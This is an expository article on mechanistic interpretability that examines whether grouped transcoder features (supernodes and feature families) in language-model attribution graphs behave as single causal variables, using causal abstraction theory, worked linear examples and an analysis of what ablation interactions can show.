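# Testing whether a group of features acts as one causal variable

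## What are supernodes and feature families, and why are features grouped?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Researchers often explain its outputs with a diagram of boxes, labeled for example "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", with arrows from each box to the boxes it affects. Each box is usually a supernode, which is a set of smaller units that a researcher, or more recently a program, has grouped under one name. Even if the name fits every unit in the set, the set may not act as the single cause shown in the diagram.

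### Features, and how researchers edit them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position with many artificial neurons. Both add their results to a running vector, called the residual stream, that later layers read. Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

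To get better units, researchers train a second and simpler network on the model's internal activity. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this kind of work, give the general recipe in two lines:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is a vector of activations from one location in the model, the W's and b's are learned weights and biases, and f is a function whose outputs are never negative. Training moves h′ towards a target while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature. An active feature adds its own fixed direction, one column of W_dec, to h′ in proportion to its activation. The network is a sparse autoencoder if the target is h itself, and a transcoder if the target is the MLP's output for h. A researcher can replace the MLP with a transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from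 one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The dictionaries are large, but only a small fraction of each one's features are active on any given token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. In the largest, about 235 features were active on an average token. People name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. Transcoders are imperfect substitutes for the real MLPs. In an 18-layer research model, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the MLPs on only about half of a set of test prompts.

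A feature's contribution is its activation times its direction, so a researcher can edit it while the model runs. Ablation removes the contribution by setting the activation to zero or to some reference value. Steering sets the activation to a chosen multiple of its normal value, which may be negative. Ameisen and colleagues often steered with negative multiples because zeroing a feature frequently had too little effect on the model's prediction. They suspect that each feature captures only part of the mechanism it belongs to, which is also part of their reasoning for grouping features.

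### From an attribution graph to a box

An attribution graph puts the features that are active on one prompt into a single picture. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes that stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for the prompt, and with those frozen every direct interaction between features is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t then has the weight

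A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the connection strength between the two. Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its input before thresholding.

A raw graph of this kind can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning the nodes with little influence on the output cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at a glance, so the next step is to merge nodes.

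One of Ameisen and colleagues' worked examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts, and those differences might well matter in other texts. For an acronym, all that matters is that the word begins with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same set of downstream nodes. So the researchers put them in one box in their diagram. The box for "say D_", which promotes D as the first of the missing letters, has six features, and the box for "say _A" has one.

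Ameisen and colleagues may group features into a supernode because they are active over similar contexts, have similar links to the input tokens or similar effects on the output tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. The choice of criterion depends on "the facet which is important for the claim" about the mechanism. They would also like the features in a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on downstream nodes.

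It makes sense to want a supernode's members to have effects of the same sign, since a supernode in which one member raises the probability of "Austin" and another lowers it has no clear direction as a whole. Wanting members to promote each other is an odder preference. Edges in the graph run only from earlier layers to later ones, so two members in the same layer cannot promote each other, however similar they are, and between members in different layers the promotion goes only one way. A supernode whose members are linked by promotion therefore looks more like a chain, with earlier features promoting later ones, than a set of copies. Ameisen and colleagues describe both properties as things they "generally want", not as strict requirements.

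The features in a supernode can be only loosely related. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the same researchers built a supernode that contains features for the name "Michael", a feature for the token pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some features with several unrelated meanings. One of these is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan, but they included it because it shared a facet that mattered on this prompt. The supernode works as shorthand for "whatever the model has retrieved about this person", but we would need further evidence to call it a single quantity.

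The arrows between supernodes also need weights. For each feature in the target supernode, Ameisen and colleagues add up the edges from all the features in the source supernode. They then average these sums over the target's features, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their own supernode. An arrow from a supernode of five features to one of six thus replaces up to thirty edges with one number. Little is lost if those edges were similar, but you can't tell from the number alone whether they were.

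Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, counted the groups in 15 graphs that people had annotated by hand for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The graphs averaged 6.6 groups each, with about five features per group. Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, which is the main reason Patel and colleagues, among others, now automate the grouping.

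### Why one concept turns up as many features

The best-documented reason for grouping features is feature splitting. A dictionary, especially a large one, tends to contain several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might split concepts less, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

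A related problem is feature absorption, in which a very specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, a feature for US cities might be active for all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. To represent US cities as a single concept, researchers have to group the general feature with the specific ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their supernodes are an "ad-hoc" way around such problems.

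Features are also duplicated across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapses these into features at the first layer, so it does some of the grouping by itself. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, and an analyst who merged all the Copenhagen features into one supernode by hand could miss it too.

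Researchers still need to group units when they use neurons instead of features from trained dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) argues for getting as much as possible out of the original neurons, in part because learned features have drawbacks of their own. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automatic system for describing graphs of neurons, and one of its main steps was still to cluster those neurons into supernodes.

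Whether merging features is helpful depends on why there are several of them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe an unresolved case in a 2025 review of circuit research by five organisations. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features dedicated to the "-ent" rhyme. The model may really combine several rough heuristics, or it may have one representation of the rhyme that the transcoder has split into pieces. The features' labels would look much the same in either case. Merging the features would hide the mechanism in the first case and recover an existing variable in the second.

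### Feature families

A supernode belongs to one prompt, while the idea of a feature family came from work on whole collections of text. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) of more than 420,000 abstracts of papers in astronomy and computer science. They noticed clusters in which one "parent" feature was active on many abstracts and several "child" features were each active on fewer. They suggested that the parent stands for a broad concept that the children share. They distinguished these families, which occur within a single dictionary, from feature splitting, which they studied by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

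They found families using only data on which features were active together. For every pair of features, they counted the abstracts on which both were active and divided by the number on which the first was active. They dropped pairs that scored below 0.1 and connected the remaining features in a tree, keeping the strongest links. Each link pointed from the more frequently active feature to the less frequently active one, and everything below a root counted as a family. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find finer families within the coarse ones. A typical family had five to seven members.

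Children of one parent seldom activate together, though this pattern is much clearer in some dictionaries than in others. In the smallest astronomy dictionary, a parent and child were active together about eleven times as often as two children were. In the largest computer-science dictionary, the ratio was only 1.2. Where the hierarchy holds, the children are more like alternatives, with one or two active in a given text, whereas the three members of the "Digital" box were all active on the same word.

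O'Neill and colleagues also tried using feature families to control a search tool for scientific papers. They raised or lowered every feature in a family by a uniform adjustment, then asked a language model to identify the changed concept from the new search results. This worked about as well as adjusting single features. Lowering a family did better than having a language model rewrite the search query in plain words, but raising one did not. The researchers reasonably guess that emphasising a general concept does not necessarily require activating every narrow version of it, which hints that a family may not act as a single variable.

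In a broader sense, a feature family is any set of related features grouped across many inputs, either because they are active together or because each represents part of one wider concept.

### A label or a cause

A group of features can be a label that makes a graph readable, or it can be part of a claim about what causes what. Using the same diagram for both is a problem.

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped features into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", and they describe this grouping as a way to get "a simplified depiction" of the computation. If that is all a supernode is, it succeeds when it helps a reader find the main path through many nodes, even if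 some features in "Texas" have somewhat different functions from others.

But the diagram also supports the stronger claim that the model reaches its answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. This claim treats "Texas" as an intermediate cause. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by inhibiting each group of features in the real model and measuring the effect on the other groups and on the output. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, which is good practice because it stops anyone from changing a group to suit the result. Inhibiting a whole group can confirm that the "Texas" features jointly matter for "Austin", but it doesn't show whether they matter in the same way or whether two of them produce the whole effect.

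Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced these supernodes, write that the coherence of their groupings "warrants evaluation", but they did not try to quantify it and left readers to judge whether the groups were sensible. They call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective". They also acknowledge that manual grouping probably loses information and that their checks were coarse, since they typically perturbed several features at once and looked at the direction of the effect.

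Their case for grouping anyway is reasonable. They think a single feature often does only part of a job that several features share, and they call such features "partial contributors". If they are right, leaving the features ungrouped would also mislead, because each would look weaker and more peculiar than the component it belongs to.

However, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes on two-digit addition when they labelled features from example texts alone. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to a pair of inputs ending in 6 and 9. In addition, researchers can correct such labels by plotting a feature's behaviour over all 10,000 possible problems, but no such plot exists in less orderly domains. Ameisen and colleagues think boxes such as "harmful request" probably lump together features that play specialised roles at different depths of the model. If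 features are grouped because their labels are similar, and labels go wrong this easily, then some boxes will hold features that have little in common except a mistaken label.

Researchers have been slow to develop standards for a good group. The 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed more systematic grouping among the field's open questions. In April 2026, Arora and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear *a priori* what properties a good supernode has", because earlier grouping had been manual, and they had to write their own criteria. Meanwhile, the practice has spread to models that process images as well as text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to these models, and human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team at Anthropic, where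 the method took its present form, has shifted much of its effort over the past year from decomposing models completely to research with nearer-term safety uses.

Supernodes are widely used, but what they represent remains unsettled. For example, the three "Digital" features have positive edges to the same downstream nodes on one prompt about an acronym. It is unclear whether that is enough to make them one cause, or whether they are three causes whose effects happen to coincide on that prompt.

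## What must be true for a group to be one causal variable?

Doctors long treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, although the total combines substances that act in opposite ways. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a simplified version with invented numbers. The total has two parts, HDL and LDL, and each is either high or low. High LDL tends to cause heart disease and high HDL tends to prevent it. When one is high and the other low, the total is "medium". The chance of heart disease at a medium total is 10% with high HDL and low LDL, but 80% with low HDL and high LDL.

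So there is no definite answer to what would happen if a doctor set a patient's total to medium. In the example, the risk for the whole population is about 48%, so the change could either cut the risk or raise it. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. They would accept an answer that gives the full range of possible effects, one that weights the effects by their probability, or simply "can't tell". A single number presented as the effect of medium cholesterol would be misleading. A randomised trial would produce such a number, because its results would not show that another drug could reach the same total by a different route and have the opposite effect. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that real diet experiments did contradict each other, with a higher total seeming to lower the risk of heart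 disease in some and raise it in others.

A researcher who steers the "Texas" features in an attribution graph by doubling every one of them tests only one of many ways to get "more Texas". If this makes "Austin" more likely, we still don't know whether a different mixture of the same features would have the same effect.

### Same value, same effects

The group value is the single quantity or category meant to summarise all the members' activations. A realisation is a pattern of activations that yields a given group value. In the cholesterol example, the total is the group value, and high HDL with low LDL is one realisation of "medium".

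A group is one causal variable, for a given explanation, if any two settings of its features that give the group the same value have the same effects on everything else in the explanation.

A supernode label such as "Texas" usually names a set of features without defining a value for the set. Woodward points out in *Downward Causation and Levels*, a philosophical paper on causes at different scales, that only variables, which can take different values, stand in causal relations. In this strict sense, the voltage across a cell membrane can be a cause, but the membrane itself can't. Treating the "Texas" features as one variable therefore requires choosing a summary, such as a sum or a category. With one summary, the features may pass a test for acting as one variable, while with another they may fail.

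The group value is also not an extra part of the model, so a researcher can't raise "Texas" without changing some of its members. Total cholesterol likewise can't rise unless at least one of its components changes. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) treats the link between total cholesterol and its components (it counts a third, VLDL) as a constraint rather than a causal equation, and does the same for the link between a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

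Whether a group passes depends on which effects the explanation covers. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines change the risks so that a medium total gives a 30% chance of heart disease however that total is made up, and the total now has a definite effect on heart disease. But their example includes another disease that depends on HDL alone, with a 90% risk when HDL is high and 20% when it is low. Setting the total to medium still has no definite effect on that disease. By the same reasoning, the three "Digital" features in the acronym prompt could be one variable in an explanation of why the model wrote "DAG", even if they have different effects in an essay about digital cameras.

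Woodward (2018) calls this relation conditional irrelevance, and introduced it in *Explanatory Autonomy* to explain why sciences can often ignore fine detail. For example, once you know a gas's temperature, each molecule's position and speed make almost no further difference to the pressure. The definition requires that the detailed variables and the summary both matter to the outcome. It also requires that, when an intervention holds the summary at some value, any further change to the details consistent with that value leaves the outcome unchanged. If a group meets these conditions, we can leave out its internal detail without losing anything about that outcome. Woodward claims only that the coarser explanation is permissible, not that it is better than the detailed one. It is also permissible only for some outcomes. The usual summary variables for a gas don't account for its specific heat,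 which requires quantum mechanics to explain.

Researchers can also use this condition to find the groups. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona did so in 2016 with an approach called causal feature learning. In their study of El Niño, they started with wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of points across the equatorial Pacific. They looked for a coarse wind variable and a coarse temperature variable such that setting the first to a given value would have a well-defined effect on the second, whichever matching wind pattern was used. One of the temperature states they found was what people ordinarily call El Niño. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses this study as a running example. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, have mostly grouped features by their labels or contexts first and examined the effects afterwards.

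### Two routes that must agree

The condition extends from a single group to a whole diagram. Take a detailed causal model L, here the language model with its features, and a simple one H, here the diagram of boxes. A function τ turns any state of L into a state of H by working out every box's group value from its members. A second function, ω, pairs each intervention i on L with an intervention ω(i) on H. Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

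τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

Suppose a researcher sets the "Texas" features to some pattern of activations. She can run the model and summarise what happens downstream, or she can compute the pattern's group value, set the "Texas" box to that value, and read the prediction off the diagram. For the equation to hold, both methods must give the same answer. Two patterns with the same group value must therefore lead to the same downstream summary, because the diagram gives the same prediction for both. The equation also applies to arrows into the box. If the researcher intervenes on "Dallas" instead, the diagram must correctly predict the resulting group value of "Texas".

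Rubenstein and colleagues wrote their definition for probability distributions. Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this makes it too easy to satisfy, because important differences can average out under just the right distribution. In the cholesterol example, about 61% of people who have a medium total without any treatment get heart disease, because more of them have high LDL than high HDL. That figure is right for this population as a whole, but no possible treatment would produce it. Beckers and Halpern's stricter relation, called abstraction, has to hold separately in each context, where a context fixes everything that comes from outside the model (for a language model, the prompt). They also derive ω from τ, so nobody can choose a convenient pairing of interventions. Their simplest advice is not to merge X, Y and Z into X + Y + Z if two settings with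 the same sum can lead to different outcomes.

These definitions are hard to apply to interventions on only part of a group. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of a group all respond to two advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and the name of the winning side. This model works if the only interventions are to run or withdraw an advertisement. But if someone forces a single voter to vote yes, it isn't clear how to describe that as an intervention on the group's total, since the other 32 members can still vote either way.

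Ablating one member of a supernode does not by itself fix the group's value, because the other members can still vary. An experimenter can fix it by also holding the other members at their activations on the prompt. She should still treat each ablation as a new setting of the group rather than an extension of an earlier one, as an example from Rubenstein and colleagues shows. One member always has the value 1, a second varies, and the group value is their sum. Setting the second member to 0 makes the group value 1, and setting both to 0 makes it 0. The second intervention extends the first at the level of the members, but the group cannot be set to both 1 and 0. Rubenstein and colleagues exclude such mismatches by requiring ω to preserve the order of interventions, so if one intervention extends another in L, its counterpart in H must do so as well.

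Whether a group counts as one variable also depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their own examples of exact transformations would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions. A researcher working on a language model can set features to any values, including combinations that no text would produce, or use only states that the model reaches on other inputs, as in an interchange intervention. A group that passes under the restricted rule may fail when any values are allowed, so the claim that a group is one variable is incomplete without the set of interventions it covers.

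### Drawing the box and choosing its value

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to neural networks. The version closest to a supernode diagram is constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable has its own non-overlapping set of low-level variables and a separate function that computes its value from that set. The high-level model leaves out low-level variables that belong to no set. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern say that clustering variables this way makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions.

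Some relations between high-level and low-level models are looser. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of what Beckers and Halpern call strong abstractions in which the high-level variables don't correspond to separate clusters of low-level ones. A simple model can therefore be right about a network even if none of its variables corresponds to a particular set of features. Such a model wouldn't help justify a supernode, which is a claim about a particular set.

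Geiger and colleagues prove that any constructive grouping breaks down into three steps. Marginalisation removes the variables that the explanation ignores. Variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of all their values. Value merge then treats some of those lists as equivalent.

The separation is useful because variable merge loses no information. If the value of the "Texas" box is the full list of its members' activations, then any two realisations with the same value are identical, so they have identical effects. A researcher who draws a box round some features and names it therefore runs almost no risk of being wrong, but also claims very little. The substantive claim comes with the value merge, when the researcher replaces five activations with one number or one word.

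Grouping features can create a loop in the diagram if something outside the group lies causally between two of its members. For example, the Copenhagen and Denmark features described earlier reinforce each other from layer to layer. If all the Copenhagen features go in one box and all the Denmark features in another, arrows run both ways between the boxes, even though the model itself only runs forwards. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, rule out such groupings. Geiger and colleagues allow them and accept that the simplified model may contain loops. A reader of a supernode diagram would probably prefer the Copenhagen features in two boxes, one before "Denmark" and one after it.

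A value merge can fail by combining values that have different effects. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, X is 0 or 1 and Y equals X + 2. If both values of X are given the same name, "True", the new model no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3.

Another of their examples shows how easily a plausible summary discards too much. A small network takes two positive numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs the larger. It has three hidden units:

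h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is half the sum of the three. Since h1 and h2 are never both positive, Geiger and colleagues merge them and keep only a yes-or-no value: is x1 at least as large as x2? Their simplified model outputs x1 if the answer is yes and x2 if it is no, which is right for every input, and they present it as a constructive abstraction.

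But h1 and h2 also carry the size of the difference between the inputs. For the inputs 3 and 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 0, and the output is 3. Suppose we keep those inputs but give h1 and h2 the values they would have for the inputs 10 and 1, which are 9 and 0. The answer to the yes-or-no question is the same, so the simplified model still predicts 3, but the network outputs 6.5. The yes-or-no summary is adequate as long as people change only the inputs, but not when they edit the hidden units, as most experiments on supernodes do.

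### When the members' effects add up

If effects are linear, we can say exactly which groups pass. Suppose a group has members with activations a1, …, an, and the explanation mentions several downstream quantities, collected in a vector y. Then

y = y0 + Ba

where y0 is what the downstream quantities would be with every member at zero, and B is a matrix with one column for each member. The column for a member lists how much one unit of its activation adds to each downstream quantity. Attribution graphs have this form: the entries of B are the connection strengths between features, and y holds the downstream features' inputs before thresholding.

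One number is enough exactly when all the columns of B are parallel, meaning that each is some multiple of the same vector v. If the column for member j is cj times v, then

y = y0 + (c1a1 + c2a2 + … + cnan) v

and the sum in brackets is the group value. Whatever the members do, they can only move the downstream quantities back and forth along one line, and the group value gives the position on that line.

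If one unit of a group's first member adds (2, 1) to two downstream quantities and one unit of its second member adds (4, 2), the columns are parallel, and the group value a1 + 2a2 works. Two units of the first member or one unit of the second give a group value of 2, and either adds (4, 2). The plain sum a1 + a2 doesn't work, because one unit of either member gives a sum of 1 but the effects differ. This doesn't count against treating the group as one variable, because the scale of a feature's activation is partly a matter of convention. A feature with half the activation and a direction twice as long would contribute the same amount to the model. If the second member is measured in units half the size, the plain sum works.

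Now suppose one unit of the first member adds (2, 1) to the two downstream quantities and one unit of the second adds (1, 2). Both members promote both quantities. But it takes two units of the second member to match the effect of one unit of the first on the first quantity, and those two units add 4 to the second quantity instead of 1. No weighting of the two activations makes the members interchangeable.

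Nor does any other continuous summary. Imagine plotting the two activations on a plane and walking round a circle. Compare the summary at your position with the summary at the opposite side. By the time you have gone halfway round, the two positions have swapped, so the difference between their summaries has changed sign and must have been zero somewhere on the way. At that point two different realisations have the same group value. Since the columns aren't parallel, different realisations always have different effects, and the condition fails. (It is technically possible to pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but such a value would jump about wildly with tiny changes in the activations, and nobody would call it a single quantity.)

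For a group to be one variable, its members' effects must be in the same proportions, but their signs need not agree. Members with effects (2, 1) and (−2, −1) pass, with the group value a1 − a2, although they disagree in every sign. Members with effects (2, 1) and (1, 2) fail, even though all their effects are positive. So a supernode can satisfy Ameisen and colleagues' preference for effects of the same sign and still not be one variable. For the same reason, the "Digital" features' positive edges to the same downstream nodes are only weak evidence that those features act as one variable.

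With only one downstream quantity, every group passes, because each column of B is a single number and single numbers are always parallel. For example, if the only outcome is the model's score for the token "Austin", and the effects on it are linear, the group value can be the members' total contribution to that score. A group that combined the "Texas" features with a feature for commas and one for French verbs would still pass. On a single prompt, the effects don't need to be linear, because we could define the group value as whatever score the members produce. Woodward suspects that some further requirement is needed to exclude scattered summaries that correspond to nothing we could measure or manipulate in a coordinated way, but doesn't know how to state it precisely.

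A researcher can make the test harder to pass by including more outcomes or by fixing the summary before looking at the results. Each added outcome gives B another row and the columns another chance to differ. If she says in advance that the group value is the plain sum, she predicts that one unit of any member will have the same effect as one unit of any other, which can be false even for a single outcome.

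Merging the downstream quantities also makes the test easier to pass. The members with effects (2, 1) and (1, 2) failed when the two downstream quantities were separate. If the explanation uses only the sum of those quantities, each member adds 3 to it per unit, so a1 + a2 is a valid group value. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear systems. When every column of B has the same total, even if the columns aren't parallel, the average of the members determines their effect on the average of the downstream quantities, provided that interventions always set all the members together.

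Supernode diagrams often merge downstream features. The arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" is an average over the "say Austin" features, so the "Texas" features could affect individual "say Austin" features in quite different proportions and still look like one cause of the average. Whether this matters depends on whether "say Austin" is itself one variable. An unjustified group late in the diagram can therefore make an earlier group look like one variable when it isn't.

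The linear analysis assumes that the members don't influence one another, or that the experimenter holds the others fixed while changing one. Later thresholds can hide differences, because a downstream feature that stays inactive passes nothing on, even if its input changes. Parallel columns are then no longer necessary, but they are still sufficient, since anything the model computes from y alone depends on the members only through the group value.

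### Contributors and alternative values

So far the members have been contributors to one quantity, any of which can stand in for another at some rate of exchange. Xia and Bareinboim have an everyday example, a study of how restaurant dishes affect customers' body mass index. A food scientist proposes to replace a dish's carbohydrates, fat and protein, in grams, with its calories:

calories = 4 × carbohydrates + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

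Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both supply 36 calories, so on this hypothesis they have the same effect on body mass index. The hypothesis could be false, and even if it is true, the two might still affect blood pressure differently. But the scientist's claim is clear, and the calories per gram are weights like those in a1 + 2a2. The features in a "Texas" box could likewise each add some amount to a shared quantity, such as "how strongly the model represents Texas".

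A group might instead have one feature for Texas, one for California, one for Ohio and so on. The natural variable here is "which state", and the features stand for its alternative values, so it makes little sense to treat them as contributing to the same quantity. Their effects should differ, with Texas leading to Austin and California to Sacramento. If you tested this group for parallel effects, you would reject it because its features have different effects, even though that is what makes the group useful.

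The same condition covers both kinds of group, because it compares only realisations with the same group value. Xia and Bareinboim's definitions separate the choice of which variables to cluster from the choice of which combinations of their values to treat as the same. For calories, the second choice treats all meals with equal energy as the same. For "which state", it might do so for every pattern in which the Texas feature is clearly active and the others are not. Those patterns must all have the same effects. If a more active Texas feature makes "Austin" more likely, the category alone is too coarse, and the group value must also include how active the feature is.

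Researchers also have to decide how to treat patterns that belong to no category, such as Texas and California both being half active. Beckers and Halpern require every low-level state to have a high-level value. Geiger and colleagues let the summary be undefined for some states. This suits groups of alternatives better, but it narrows the claim because the simple model makes no prediction about those states.

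The distinction changes what an ablation means. If the "Texas" features contribute to a strength, setting them all to zero gives that strength its lowest value, and the diagram should predict the result. If they represent one value of "which state", setting them all to zero leaves the variable without a value, unless "no state" is one of the options. When the variable has no value, the diagram may not predict what the model should do next. An attribution graph for a single prompt doesn't show which reading is right, because on a prompt about Dallas the features for other states are mostly inactive and don't appear in the graph.

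The two kinds can also be nested. For example, five features may all contribute to "Texas", which is one value of the variable "which state". Where the children in O'Neill and colleagues' feature families are alternatives, raising every member by the same amount treats them as contributors and selects many values at once, which ordinary text would rarely do.

### Partial success

Trained networks will rarely meet the condition exactly. In Spirtes and Scheines's second cholesterol example, a medium total has a definite effect only because two risks happen to be equal. They note that faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference, rules out such coincidences, so they had to modify that assumption. In a network, effects might match for a reason, for instance if later layers read all the members through one shared direction, but the match would probably still be rough.

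Woodward suggests several ways to relax the requirement. The details might be irrelevant for almost all values of the variables, or for the values most likely to occur in practice. Or they might make only a small difference, so that the summary accounts for most of the variation in the outcome. Each relaxation allows somewhat ambiguous interventions. In *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a set of comments on a book about physics, Woodward adds that this kind of independence from detail is always a matter of degree in realistic cases. The El Niño model was a partial success in this sense, because its predictions only approximated the actual outcomes.

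Geiger and colleagues quantify partial success by measuring the distance between the outcomes of the two routes in the exact definition. The researcher chooses a distance measure, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average distance. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed the maximum distance, which needs no distribution.

Whether a simple model is accurate enough can depend on whether we measure its average or maximum error. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a detailed model adds two whole numbers, and a simple model keeps only the tens, so that 17 counts as 10. The simple model leaves out the carry when the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and the answer is then off by 10. The average error over all pairs is therefore 4.5, and the maximum is 10. The simple model could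 be acceptable to someone who cares about typical behaviour but not to someone who needs a guarantee.

The two members with effects (2, 1) and (1, 2) can also act approximately as one variable. If we summarise them by a1 + a2 and predict that each unit of the sum adds (1.5, 1.5), the prediction for one unit of either member is off by one half on each downstream quantity. When the two activations vary independently and by similar amounts, the sum accounts for 90% of the variation downstream, which many researchers would accept as one variable. The 90% comes from the singular values of the matrix B, which are 3 and 1. Their squares are 9 and 1, and 9 is 90% of the total.

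But if someone steers the first member up by 10 units and the second down by 10, the sum stays the same. The simple model therefore predicts no change, while the downstream quantities move by +10 and −10. If the two features are always equally active in ordinary text, the sum will predict their effects perfectly on every unedited run, and only an intervention that separates them will reveal the error.

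## What can ablating and steering members, alone and together, show?

Suppose a model stops answering "Austin" when a researcher ablates all the features in a "Texas" box together, but still answers "Austin" when she ablates any one of them alone. These results don't show that the features are copies of one thing, each able to replace the others.

Pick one outcome, such as the model's score for "Austin". Ablate each member alone and record how far the score drops, then ablate the whole group and record the drop again. The interaction is

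joint drop − sum of the single drops

Now take two members that both have activation 1, and three rules by which the output might depend on them:

| Output | Intact | One removed | Both removed | Single drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the output depends on the sum of two members, each adds its own part. If it depends on their maximum, either member is enough, so ablating one alone has no effect, and a researcher who ran only single ablations would dismiss both. If it depends on their minimum, both members are needed, so ablating either one causes the full drop, and adding the two drops counts it twice.

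In larger groups, the total interaction can be zero even when the members don't act independently, because interactions among different subsets can have opposite signs and cancel. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) both write the joint drop as the sum of the single drops plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of three has four such terms, and measuring them all takes seven ablations. A group of ten would take 1,023.

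### One variable can give any of the three results

Even when a group is one variable by construction, the interaction between its members depends on the later computation. For example, two members might both start at 1 and affect the rest of the model only through their sum, s = a1 + a2. If the outcome is s itself, the interaction is 0. If the outcome equals s up to a maximum of 1, either member alone keeps it at 1, and the interaction is +1. If the outcome is ReLU(s − 1), a later feature that stays inactive until s passes 1, removing either member switches it off, and the interaction is −1.

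Members with different functions can also have a negative, positive or zero interaction. "Texas" and "capital" are separate boxes in Lindsey and colleagues' diagram. If the model reaches "Austin" only when both are active, their interaction will be negative. A "Texas" feature and a feature that stores the pair Dallas–Austin might each be enough to reach "Austin", which would give a positive interaction, though only the "Texas" feature would help with a question about the Texas state flower. A "Texas" feature and a feature for commas might each add a little to the score without interacting.

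So the interaction describes how an outcome depends on the members in combination, not whether they play the same causal role. Single ablations are more useful for testing a group value that the researcher chose beforehand. If the right summary is a1 + a2 and both members start at 1, ablating either one leaves the sum at 1, so the two runs should match on every outcome in the explanation. If the members start at different activations, the researcher can lower each by the same amount instead. A mismatch refutes the plain sum, whatever the interaction is.

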